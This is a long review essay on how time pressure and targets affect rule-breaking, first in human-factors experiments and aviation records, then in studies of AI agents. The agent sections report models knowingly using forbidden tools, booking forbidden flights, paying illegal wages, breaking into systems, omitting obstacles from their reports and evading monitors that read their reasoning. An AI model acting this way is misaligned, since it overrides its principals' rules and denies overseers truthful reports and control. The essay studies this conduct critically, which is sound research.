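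Meyer and colleagues did not compare the kinds of error at the two settings, but there is some reason to think they differed. While the researchers were calibrating the rival, the students said they had started to choose aircraft for short-term gain and accept a greater chance of error. That is a change of strategy, and a slower test might never have produced those errors. The multiplier is also uncertain. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which time pressure made errors 14 times as likely and a handbook for nuclear plants with an assumed factor of 10 under stress, while the factor differed among their own three students. So far, the method can be used to identify who copes badly with pressure, but not to estimate how often controllers fail on an ordinary day.

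### Complacency

Bainbridge argued that people are poor monitors of dependable machines. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this on 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program checked for faults.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, and 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. An automated program always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. When the program missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers had warned everyone that the program was imperfect.

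After about 20 minutes, people with a consistent program caught far fewer of its misses than people with a changeable one. In the group of 24, those with the changeable program soon caught more than 80 percent of the misses. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and those who had worked with a consistent program improved but never did as well as the others.

People watched a program that consistently missed seven faults in 16 no more closely than one that missed two. At least within this range, it was the program's consistency that reduced their attention. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. The researchers had also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, so "complacency" may be a harsh word for roughly following instructions.

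Commercial software is usually much more reliable than this. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people would also be complacent at 99 percent reliability. With the same number of faults, a program that reliable would miss about one an hour, so a two-hour experiment would yield only about two observations per person. In a companion experiment, they found no lasting loss of performance when people took a task back after ten minutes of automation. Ten minutes is too short to test Bainbridge's claim that operators lose skill when they seldom run the plant by hand.

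### Decision aids when time is short

In many jobs, people make the decisions and use automation only for advice. Time pressure might make them follow the advice without thinking, or leave them no time to consider it.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people looking for targets in a drone simulation depended more on an automated aid when hurried. This improved their results when the aid was very reliable and worsened them when it was not. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes also used automation more often under time pressure, but did not significantly change their strategy.

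*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) shows why reliance is hard to measure. In the experiment, 129 people viewed pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it for 17.7 percent of pairs after a two-second view and 14.8 percent after a ten-second view. The advice raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points at two seconds and 12 at ten. But as Hua and colleagues point out, hurried people made more initial mistakes, so they had more occasions to disagree with the system and switch to its answer.

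People are usually kept in the process to catch the system's errors, so the cases where the system was wrong are the more important test. In those cases, seeing the system's verdict reduced accuracy by 44 percent after a two-second view and by 31 percent after a ten-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only two wrong verdicts at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

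Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure worsened performance with or without an aid. When people inspected the bag first and then saw the advice, time pressure worsened performance only for those without an aid. This suggests that showing advice after the reviewer's own inspection could be a simple precaution, though it adds a step for the reviewer.

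In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search a simulated medical image for target letters. A highly reliable aid removed the harm from time pressure, but people searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, and they followed its recommendations without checking them thoroughly.

In another luggage experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that time pressure made people rely more on an automated aid. They gave 45 novices either ten seconds or five to check each bag. Accuracy was 90.4 percent with ten seconds and 83.7 percent with five, and most of the difference came from missed guns and knives. Some of those misses may be due to the scoring, because the researchers counted running out of time as clearing the bag.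 The aid was right 85 percent of the time, and participants did slightly better without it (88.3 against 86.3 percent), so they had good reason not to rely on it.

Time pressure raised reliance on automation in several of these experiments and clearly lowered it in none. Whether that is good depends on whether the machine or the hurried person is more accurate, and people can't always tell which is. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to accept or reject a program's advice on which drone to send on a mission. Participants were less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25. A more transparent program helped them overall but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time.

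More time did not make people good supervisors. Even after a ten-second view, Hua's participants were right only 79.8 percent of the time with the system's help, while the system alone would have scored 92.3 percent. Rieger and Manzey's human-machine teams also mostly did worse than the machine alone. The participants overruled good advice and accepted bad advice, so a firm that adds such a reviewer may end up with more errors than before, even if the reviewer has plenty of time.

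### Lying under time pressure and under targets

All these errors were honest ones. For corner-cutting, the nearest experiments concern people who lie for small sums of money.

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, asked people to roll a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. When people rolled once, their reports averaged close to 3.5 without a time limit and clearly higher with an eight-second limit. In another version, people rolled three times but had to report the first roll. Even unhurried people inflated their reports somewhat in this version, perhaps because a high later roll gave them an excuse. The researchers concluded that lying for gain is the automatic response and that people need time to overcome it.

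Later studies have not supported this idea. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the single-roll experiment twice with larger samples and found no effect of time pressure. *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (Capraro, Schulz and Rand, 2019) found that 1,389 people given a chance to profit by deceiving another player were more honest when hurried.

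*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues, including Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, partly reconciles these findings. It pooled 73 estimates of how many people lied, covering 12,711 participants. Pushing people to rely on intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.5 when the lie hurt nobody in particular, enough to raise the share of liars from 30 to 39 percent. It had no significant effect when the lie hurt an identifiable person. The increase might extend to people who skip safety checks, since they usually have no particular victim in mind. However, time pressure was only one of several methods used to make people rely on intuition, and results varied widely between studies.

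These experiments are also hard to apply to work for a more basic reason. An eight-second limit shows what people do before they can think, but a team three weeks from a deadline has plenty of time to consider what it could leave out and who would notice.

Quotas are a closer match. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had students make words from sets of letters in short rounds and mark their own work. They told some students to do their best and gave others a target number of words, with or without a cash reward for reaching it. Students who missed a target were more likely to overstate their score than students told to do their best, even when no money depended on it. Those who fell just short were especially likely to overstate.

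Because the researchers assigned the targets, the extra false reports can be attributed to those targets. But the researchers could not assign who fell just short, so those students may have differed from the rest. Claiming one extra word is also a smaller lie than claiming five. Even so, this is the best experimental evidence that speed pressure causes corner-cutting. A student who writes down a ninth word that doesn't exist is acting much like a technician who signs for an inspection that never took place.

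### When pressure makes checking more efficient

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 participants write software test cases and review requirements for defects, with and without time pressure. Under pressure, people achieved more per hour on both tasks. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations for reviewing requirements and 1.28 for writing tests, which means a typical hurried tester was more efficient than roughly 90 percent of unhurried ones. The researchers found no significant fall in the total people achieved and no significant rise in frustration.

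A study with a sample this size could have missed a modest loss of quality. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend only moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured tasks. The result is still evidence against the simplest version of the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which every minute saved is taken from checking. People with plenty of time may waste some of it, and a mild deadline could cut the wasted time first. In the dot experiments, by contrast, each decision took less than a second and there was no idle time to cut.

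*More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) compared students who had two hours to test a program with students who could take as long as they liked. Together, five testers with two hours each found 71 percent more defects than one unhurried tester who took about ten hours. Some of the gain must come from having more testers, so it isn't an effect of time pressure alone. The comparison is still relevant to a manager deciding how to divide ten hours of testing.

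### Experts and professionals

A major strength of this research is that the experimenter assigns the pressure. However, many of the participants were students or other novices who spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task where mistakes had little or no consequence for them. Experts might cope better with the pressure.

Chess tournaments offer a test of time pressure, although organisers rather than experimenters set the pace. Vidulich and Tsang (2016), in *Expert Performance and Time Pressure*, used a chess program to measure how much worse each move by 13 grandmasters was than the best available. The players had met the same opponents at normal speed and in five-minute blitz games at a tournament in 1999. Over a 40-move game, blitz cuts the time per move thirtyfold, from nearly four minutes to about seven seconds, but the average loss per move a little more than doubled, from 0.18 to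 0.41 on the program's scale. It rose for every one of the 13. Skill also mattered, as Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost less per move in blitz than the lowest-rated of the 13 did at normal speed.

Professionals can also slow down, which most of these experiments prevent. *Validation of an Empiric Method for Safety Assessment of Multi Remote Tower* (Meyer, Peukert and colleagues, 2019) compared the control of two airports with the control of one, using eight tower controllers with an average of 24 years' experience. It did not vary time pressure. In 32 simulated runs, the controllers made one error across hundreds of small surprise tests, such as a moose on the runway or a sudden question about the wind. When the work was harder, they kept their usual pace or took longer, which the researchers interpret as compensating for risk. Six of the eight had practised the same tests in an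 earlier round, and people tend to be unusually alert in a simulator, so the result probably understates how often controllers would err at work. It still suggests that experiments with a fixed time limit exaggerate the danger for workers who control their own pace. Such experiments are a better guide to jobs where a queue, a quota or a machine sets the pace.

Laboratory experiments can measure how well people catch planned failures, but not how often a faster system produces failures that nobody has thought of. Parasuraman's team scripted each gauge fault, and Hua's team chose which faces the recognition system would get wrong. Larger samples of professionals would not solve this problem, because researchers would still have to know what counts as a failure before they could score it.

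## Experiments on AI agents under deadlines and other pressure

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model reads its instructions and a record of everything done so far, writes a request to use a tool such as a search or a payment, and gets the result back as text. Experimenters can put pressure on an agent by sending messages about deadlines or losses, by making the permitted tool fail, by shrinking the agent's budget, or by setting a target that no permitted action can reach. Researchers can see each violation in the log, whereas in the die-roll experiments they could infer lying only from averages. But like the experiments on people, these tests cover only the kinds of failure researchers defined in advance.

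### A forbidden tool that always works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 5,874 tasks, pairing each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure. The scenarios involve cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or take control of others. In each scenario, the agent has a job in an organisation, a task, and two simulated tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do.

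Every call to the permitted tool returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the agent's request. The agent has up to 12 turns to try again, write a message, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it has not used the forbidden tool by then, it receives a message that adds pressure and gets up to 12 more turns. There are 12 such messages, each stronger than the last, ranging from automated notices to messages from board members. Giving up only brings the next message sooner. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has worked through all 13 levels (one without a message and 12 with), which takes at most 156 turns. The agent can see the whole history throughout the run.

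The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of more power, and assurances that nobody will notice. As the deadline in the messages shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the consequences of delay become more serious, the wording becomes more urgent, more resources are offered, and progress checks become more frequent.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent used the forbidden tool.

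| Model | Before any message | By the last message, all kinds of pressure | By the last message, deadlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered correctly in more than 99 percent of scenarios. This fits the word "knowingly" in the definition of corner-cutting better than most evidence about people does. However, when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings unchanged, the average score rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and o3's score rose from 10.5 to 40.3 percent. The whole sequence of pressure messages had raised o3's score by only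 eight percentage points.

### Pressure or more chances to fail?

The 46.9 percent is the share of runs that contained a violation, not a failure rate per action, and it can only rise as runs get longer. The baseline covers one level of up to 12 turns, while the final score covers up to 13 levels, so the runs under pressure also had far more chances to include a violation.

Repeated chances to fail could raise a model's score considerably, even if the pressure had no effect. If o3 had a 2.2 percent chance of a violation at every level, regardless of the messages, its chance of at least one violation would reach 25 percent after 13 levels, more than twice its actual score. The same calculation takes GPT-4o from 4.7 to 47 percent, almost exactly what Sehwag and colleagues measured. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did clearly worse than calculated, with a measured score of 77.8 percent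 against a calculated 39.

The calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition because it treats all tasks as equally tempting. If a model always gives in on some tasks and never on others, extra levels don't change its final score. For most of the models, then, the final score alone isn't enough to separate the effect of pressure from that of a longer run.

The timing of the violations is more informative. If each task had its own fixed chance of a violation at every level, first violations would be most common at the opening level and then decline, because the tasks most likely to produce violations would drop out early. For half of the models, first violations instead became more common at the level where the first message arrived. Of all o3's violations, 20 percent came before any message and 35 percent at the next level. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 5 and 35 percent. The chance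 of a violation had therefore risen between the two levels. The message may have caused the increase, but the agent had also just spent up to 12 turns on a tool that didn't work, and those errors were still in its history.

There is some reason to doubt that the deadline itself had much effect. The first of the twelve messages is the mildest, with any deadline more than six months away. Yet by the end of that level, o3 had committed 55 percent of its violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74 percent. The six kinds of pressure also had similar effects, with averages from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for money. If an agent breaks a rule about as often for a promotion as for a deadline, it is more likely responding to something both conditions share, such as the broken tool or the repeated demand to finish. A comparison in which the tool keeps failing and the follow-up messages only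 ask the agent to try again would show how much the pressure adds.

PropensityBench is good evidence that many models will knowingly break a rule when the permitted route stays blocked and someone keeps asking for the result, but it is much weaker evidence about speed pressure.

### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, created a direct conflict between the user's goal and the rules. In one task, the user had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the agent was not allowed to book flights. The agent searched for trains, tried again, and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It decided to book a flight, reasoning that the urgency justified an exception. When the request contained no urgent wording, the agent also found no workable train, but it declined the task.

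The researchers built such conflicts into tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario. They measured rule adherence as the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step. They counted a task as a goal success even if the agent broke a rule along the way. When the goal was impossible within the rules, they also counted a well-explained refusal as a success.

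| Model | Rule adherence, low to high pressure | Goal success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety in order to succeed. GPT-4o fits this description, since it followed fewer rules under pressure and achieved more goals. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, and it also achieved less. Three of the five models did worse on both measures, so pressure seems to have disrupted their performance generally rather than led them to trade safety for success.

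Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help. Its adherence fell by 0.180 with this step and 0.166 without it, a difference too small to show that the step did harm. Repeating the rules prominently in its instructions did not help either, as adherence still fell by 0.172.

The researchers had more success when they shielded the part of the agent that plans from urgent messages and tool failures. This reduced the fall in adherence from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. If perceived pressure were the only cause, an effective shield should have eliminated the fall, but about seven-eighths of it remained for GPT-4o. Either the shield let some signs of pressure through, or the high-pressure tasks were harder to complete within the rules regardless of what the agent had read.

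A preliminary experiment by Jiang and Tang supports the second explanation. They extended travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps and, separately, made the tools return occasional errors. Neither change involved an urgent message, but each reduced the share of constraints that the agents satisfied. They think smaller models lose track of the rules as the record grows. That would be an error rather than a violation, and a long run of failed calls in PropensityBench could have the same effect.

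They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse. GPT-4o rated how far each agent's written reasoning made excuses for breaking a rule, on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave its own reasoning 4.6, the highest score of the five basic agents, and gave Qwen3-8B's 1.6. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o was rating itself along with the others. In PropensityBench, which covers 12 models, the correlation between general ability and use of the forbidden tool was only about 0.10.

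### Targets that rise out of reach

The best-controlled of these experiments uses performance targets instead of deadlines. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) put eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, in charge of simulated economic decisions such as trades, wages and prices. The researchers wrote 828 cases and presented comparable decisions in three ways. In the first, the agent had a performance goal and nobody asked it to break a rule. In the second, the user asked it to break one. In the third, another character, such as a manager, pressed it to do so.

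When nobody asked them to, the eight models broke rules in 10.1 to 29.5 percent of their actions. Pressure from another character raised the violation rate for five models, most of all for Qwen2.5-7B (from 29.5 to 48.1 percent), and left it unchanged or slightly lower for the other three, including GPT-5.4 (from 11.4 to 9.4 percent). The agents were also given a limit on how much of a portfolio could go into one asset. All eight refused every time a user openly asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it in more than 90 percent of cases when they had only a target for returns. The explicit request may have reminded the models of the rule, whereas with only a target they had to recognize the conflict themselves.

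Ling and colleagues then ran agents that remembered earlier periods for 30 periods. The target became harder every ten periods for one group and stayed the same for the control group. Both groups had the same number of chances to fail, which removes the main weakness of PropensityBench.

| Violations under rising targets, average of eight models | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
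| Portfolio manager | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Employer setting wages | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

The control group committed no violations in either role, so the rising targets caused the violations, much as assigned targets caused students to overstate their scores. In a third role, setting prices on a digital platform, rising targets made almost no difference.

The wage results help to explain why. In the last ten periods, the target wage was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320, so an agent could meet the target only by breaking the law. Five of the eight models paid an illegal wage at least some of the time, and Qwen3-Max always did. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the legal minimum. In the middle ten periods, the target was already stricter than at the start, but no model paid an illegal wage. The portfolio managers also began to break the limit only when no permitted trade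 could reach the target. Making the target harder had no visible effect when the agent could still meet it within the rules.

The other two experiments also gave agents goals they could not reach within the rules. In PropensityBench the permitted tool never works, and Jiang and Tang wrote tasks in which the goal required what the rules forbade. Together the three studies are stronger evidence about impossible demands than about urgent ones. Violations don't require an impossible demand, though, since Ling and colleagues also found them in single decisions where the only pressure was an ordinary performance goal.

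The portfolio violation rate covers only the actions an agent took, so an agent that declined to trade in most periods but exceeded the limit whenever it traded would score 100 percent.

Rasmussen's theory of drift predicts that corner-cutting grows slowly under steady pressure. Ling and colleagues raised their target in steps, and most models went from full compliance to almost constant violation in a single step. They warn that a supervisor watching for a gradual rise would notice too late, but a sudden change is expected when the target itself jumps. Violations also didn't keep growing once the portfolio target was out of reach. Qwen3-Max's violation rate fell from 100 percent in the middle periods to 60 percent in the last ten. The experiment lasted thirty periods and moved the target twice, so it is a poor test of a theory about years of cost-cutting.

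### Stated deadlines and real time limits

Unlike a technician's deadline, a deadline in PropensityBench exists only as text. An agent told that one hour is left has the same 12 turns as it did when the deadline was six months away, and nothing happens when the hour is up. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their pressure also consists only of text. They regard their results as a lower limit on the danger in real use, where the stakes are higher. That is possible, but real agents can often ask a supervisor for more time or a change to the rule, which would lower the rate.

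Stated deadlines and real limits can cause failures in different ways. A stated deadline can only affect what an agent decides to do, because it doesn't reduce the agent's capacity to work. A real limit on time or computing power can stop even a careful agent from finishing a check. This can happen without any pressure if the agent doesn't know about the limit.

Many agents do not track time well. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes agents negotiating under real-time limits of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Agents that saw the remaining time at every turn did better than agents told only the total at the start. Both groups had the same limit, so the agents told only the total evidently could not keep track of the time themselves. To check whether a reminder alone would explain the advantage, the researchers also tried repeating the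 original total at every turn and telling agents to estimate the time left.

*Timely Machine* (2026) reports that when researchers cut the time allowed for reasoning tasks by a quarter, Qwen3-8B and similar models did not adapt and failed to finish in time. A model of the same size that the researchers had trained to consult a timer shortened its reasoning and finished more of the tasks. On easier mathematics problems, most of the answers it delivered on time were also correct, so it lost little there by stopping sooner. The human testers similarly became more efficient under moderate pressure. A timer may not be enough for an untrained model, however. *AgentTime* (2026), which studied whether agents can work for a requested length of time, found that they still fail at such tasks even when they have timestamps.

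Real clocks also make experiments hard to repeat, because a model's speed depends on the computers that run it and on how busy they are. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a simulated workplace, avoids this with an artificial clock that advances 30 seconds each time the model takes a turn. The working day is the same length for every model and ends whether or not the agent has finished. This limit is between a stated deadline and a real one, because it has consequences but doesn't depend on the hardware. At that rate, an hour allows 120 turns, so even the most urgent deadline in PropensityBench would allow ten times as many turns as the agent gets at each level.

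*Timely Machine* counts tasks finished on time, and Ling and colleagues count broken rules. A test of whether speed pressure leads to corner-cutting would need to measure both. Suppose a task takes 40 turns, including six for a compulsory check. With the clock from *CoworkerBench*, an agent needs 20 minutes to do the task properly and 17 minutes to do it without the check. Researchers could give some agents 30 minutes, some 21 and some 18, with the same wording in the instructions. If agents skipped the check more often at 21 minutes than at 30, the difference would be an effect of tight time alone. At 18 minutes, an agent has to skip the check or miss the deadline, so violations there would show how agents respond when they cannot meet both requirements.

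### Newer models

The models in PropensityBench date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since trained against some of this behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a new test based on an incident two months earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The test gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to act on. OpenAI found that, without the safeguards used in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

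This is a large improvement on the kind of task where earlier models failed most, and it is evidence against the claim that agents inevitably break rules when a task is impossible. How low we can conclude the true rate of violations is depends on the number of cases. For example, a hundred cases with no violations would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3 percent.

A greater difficulty is that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Air traffic controllers are also unusually alert in a simulator, but researchers would have to observe them in a real tower to see the difference. With an AI agent, researchers could in principle compare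 logs from tests with logs from ordinary use.

OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces the company's summary of its safety tests. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. The evasion result casts doubt on methods like Jiang and Tang's, which look for excuses in an agent's written reasoning.

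OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the omissions "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they became more common in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. The same models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent can get better at following rules while its reports become less reliable.

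For a supervisor, an omission of this kind can be as serious as a skipped check. Suppose a payments agent cannot open one supplier's file, pays all the other suppliers and reports that the job is done. The manager could have fixed the problem that afternoon, but instead learns of it weeks later, when the supplier complains. The omission has used up most or all of the intervention time, even though the agent made no wrong payment.

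OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. If a clearer instruction is enough to make an agent mention the missing file, some of these omissions may be closer to what HSE calls errors than to violations. The agent may have omitted the obstacle because it did not treat it as something its report had to include, rather than because it wanted to finish no matter what.

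## Accident and incident records from aviation

Airline records are the strongest evidence against the simple view that more automation and more traffic bring more accidents. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the ten years to 2015 with the ten years to 2025. Departures rose by 22 percent between the two decades, while fatal accidents per departure fell by 60 percent. The number of fatal accidents therefore fell by about half (1.22 × 0.40 = 0.49), to 31 in the second decade, or about one every four months. Perrow's forecast that growing air travel would bring monthly catastrophes has so far been wrong, even if every fatal accident counts as a catastrophe.

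More air traffic creates more opportunities for accidents, but it doesn't necessarily make crews hurry, because airlines have added flights largely by adding aircraft. Evidence about speed pressure has to come from sources other than traffic figures, mainly pilots' reports and airlines' accounts.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in February 2026, covers about 35.2 million jet flights in 2025. It sorts aircraft into four generations by their cockpit and control technology.

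| Generation | In service from | New technology | Latest ten-year average, fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 |

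The first two rates date from when those aircraft were leaving service, so they also reflect the airports, radar and training of the time. The last two both cover 2016 to 2025, when generation 4's fatal accident rate was less than a third of generation 3's. The gap is wider if accidents that killed only people on the ground are excluded, with a rate of 0.02 for generation 4 and 0.13 for generation 3.

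The flight envelope is the set of limits on speed, attitude and angle to the airflow beyond which a pilot may lose control or the structure may fail (Airbus, 2023). In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A pilot who pulls the nose of an older jet up too far can stall it, meaning the air no longer flows smoothly over the wings and they lose lift. In an Airbus with envelope protection, the computers stop raising the nose before the wings reach the stall angle, provided that the sensors are working. Envelope protection is the kind of reliable automatic response Bainbridge wanted for failures that develop within seconds. It also leaves the pilot flying, so the pilot loses less practice than with an autopilot.

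Loss of control in flight caused more fatal accidents than any other category over the past 20 years. Airbus records none for generation 4 aircraft in the past decade, compared with 0.06 per million flights for generation 3. By the 3/*p* rule, 50 million flights without one would be enough to show that generation 4's rate was lower. These aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But loss of control accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.10 gap between the generations. The rest comes from other kinds of accident, which envelope protection does less to prevent.

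### Why the counts differ

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. That is about 15 times the fatal accident rate of 0.09 that Airbus gives for the same year, mostly because IATA also counts accidents that damaged the aircraft but hurt nobody, such as a tail scraping the runway.

| Source | Aircraft covered | Flights in 2025 | Accidents | Fatal accidents |
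|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Jets carrying more than 40 passengers | 35.2 million | 6 (fatal accidents and aircraft losses only) | 3 |
| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes | 33.1 million | 36 | 3 |
| IATA | Jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 million | 51 | 8 |

Boeing and Airbus each count six aircraft lost, but their lists differ. Boeing includes a 46-year-old 727 that Airbus leaves out, and Airbus includes a small Embraer jet that is too light for Boeing's list.

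A larger discrepancy concerns Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in June 2025 and killed 260 people. IATA includes it, but both manufacturers left it out because investigators had not yet established the cause. This is the main reason IATA reports 394 deaths on board in 2025 and Boeing reports 67. The 787 belongs to generation 4. Including the crash would raise that generation's ten-year rate by roughly 0.005 per million flights and leave it far below generation 3's.

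Inflation also distorts the trend in IATA's accident rates. IATA counts damage as an accident when it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and has not adjusted the threshold for inflation since 2005. Damage that once cost too little to repair to meet the threshold now counts as an accident, so safety has improved more than IATA's rates show.

### Better aircraft or better airlines?

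Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison between generations, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025, though it also attributes the long decline in accidents to regulation, safety culture and training. Comparing two generations over the same decade removes the effect of improvements that happened everywhere. But neither manufacturer adjusts its rates for which airlines fly the aircraft or where, and an airline that can afford new jets may also have better maintenance and use better airports.

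IATA's figures give some idea of how much this could matter. Airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. If audited airlines made 90 percent of generation 4's flights and 70 percent of generation 3's, and the aircraft made no difference, generation 3's accident rate would be about 1.3 times generation 4's. Even if audited airlines made all of generation 4's flights and none of generation 3's, the ratio would be 2.6, still below the actual 3.5. This suggests that audit status cannot explain the whole gap, but the check is rough. It assumes that fatal accident rates differ between audited and other airlines by the same ratio as overall accident rates, and it ignores airports and weather.

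The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence for the technology, because a safety device should mainly prevent the kind it targets, whereas good airline management should reduce every kind. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight was 91 percent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3, and the rate of fatal runway excursions was 60 percent lower. Crashes in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 87 percent from generation 2 to generation 3, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings.

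Boeing's figures for individual models are less favourable to generation 4. Over its whole service life, the original A320 family has had 0.17 aircraft losses per million departures, compared with 0.16 for the 737 models that Boeing introduced in the 1990s, which belong to generation 3. These rates are based on 32 and 23 losses, so chance could hide a modest difference but not a threefold one. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, which entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Even so, much of generation 4's advantage may be over the oldest designs in generation 3 rather than over the A320's closest rival. Airbus also assigns the 737 MAX, which crashed twice soon after its introduction, to generation 3.

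Automation also introduced new errors. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists three incidents in which A320 crews confused descent angle with descent rate. In 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick wanted a three-degree descent, but the autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent, and they almost landed three miles short. In 1990, a pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error after descending too low. In 1992, a crew approaching Strasbourg apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. Designers may not have foreseen the first error, but this type of failure was known by 1992.

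Another case in the list illustrates Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a developing fault. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive, from which the crew recovered. Accident rates already include failures of this kind, so the low rates for newer aircraft mean that automation can prevent more accidents than it causes.

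### Pilots in a hurry

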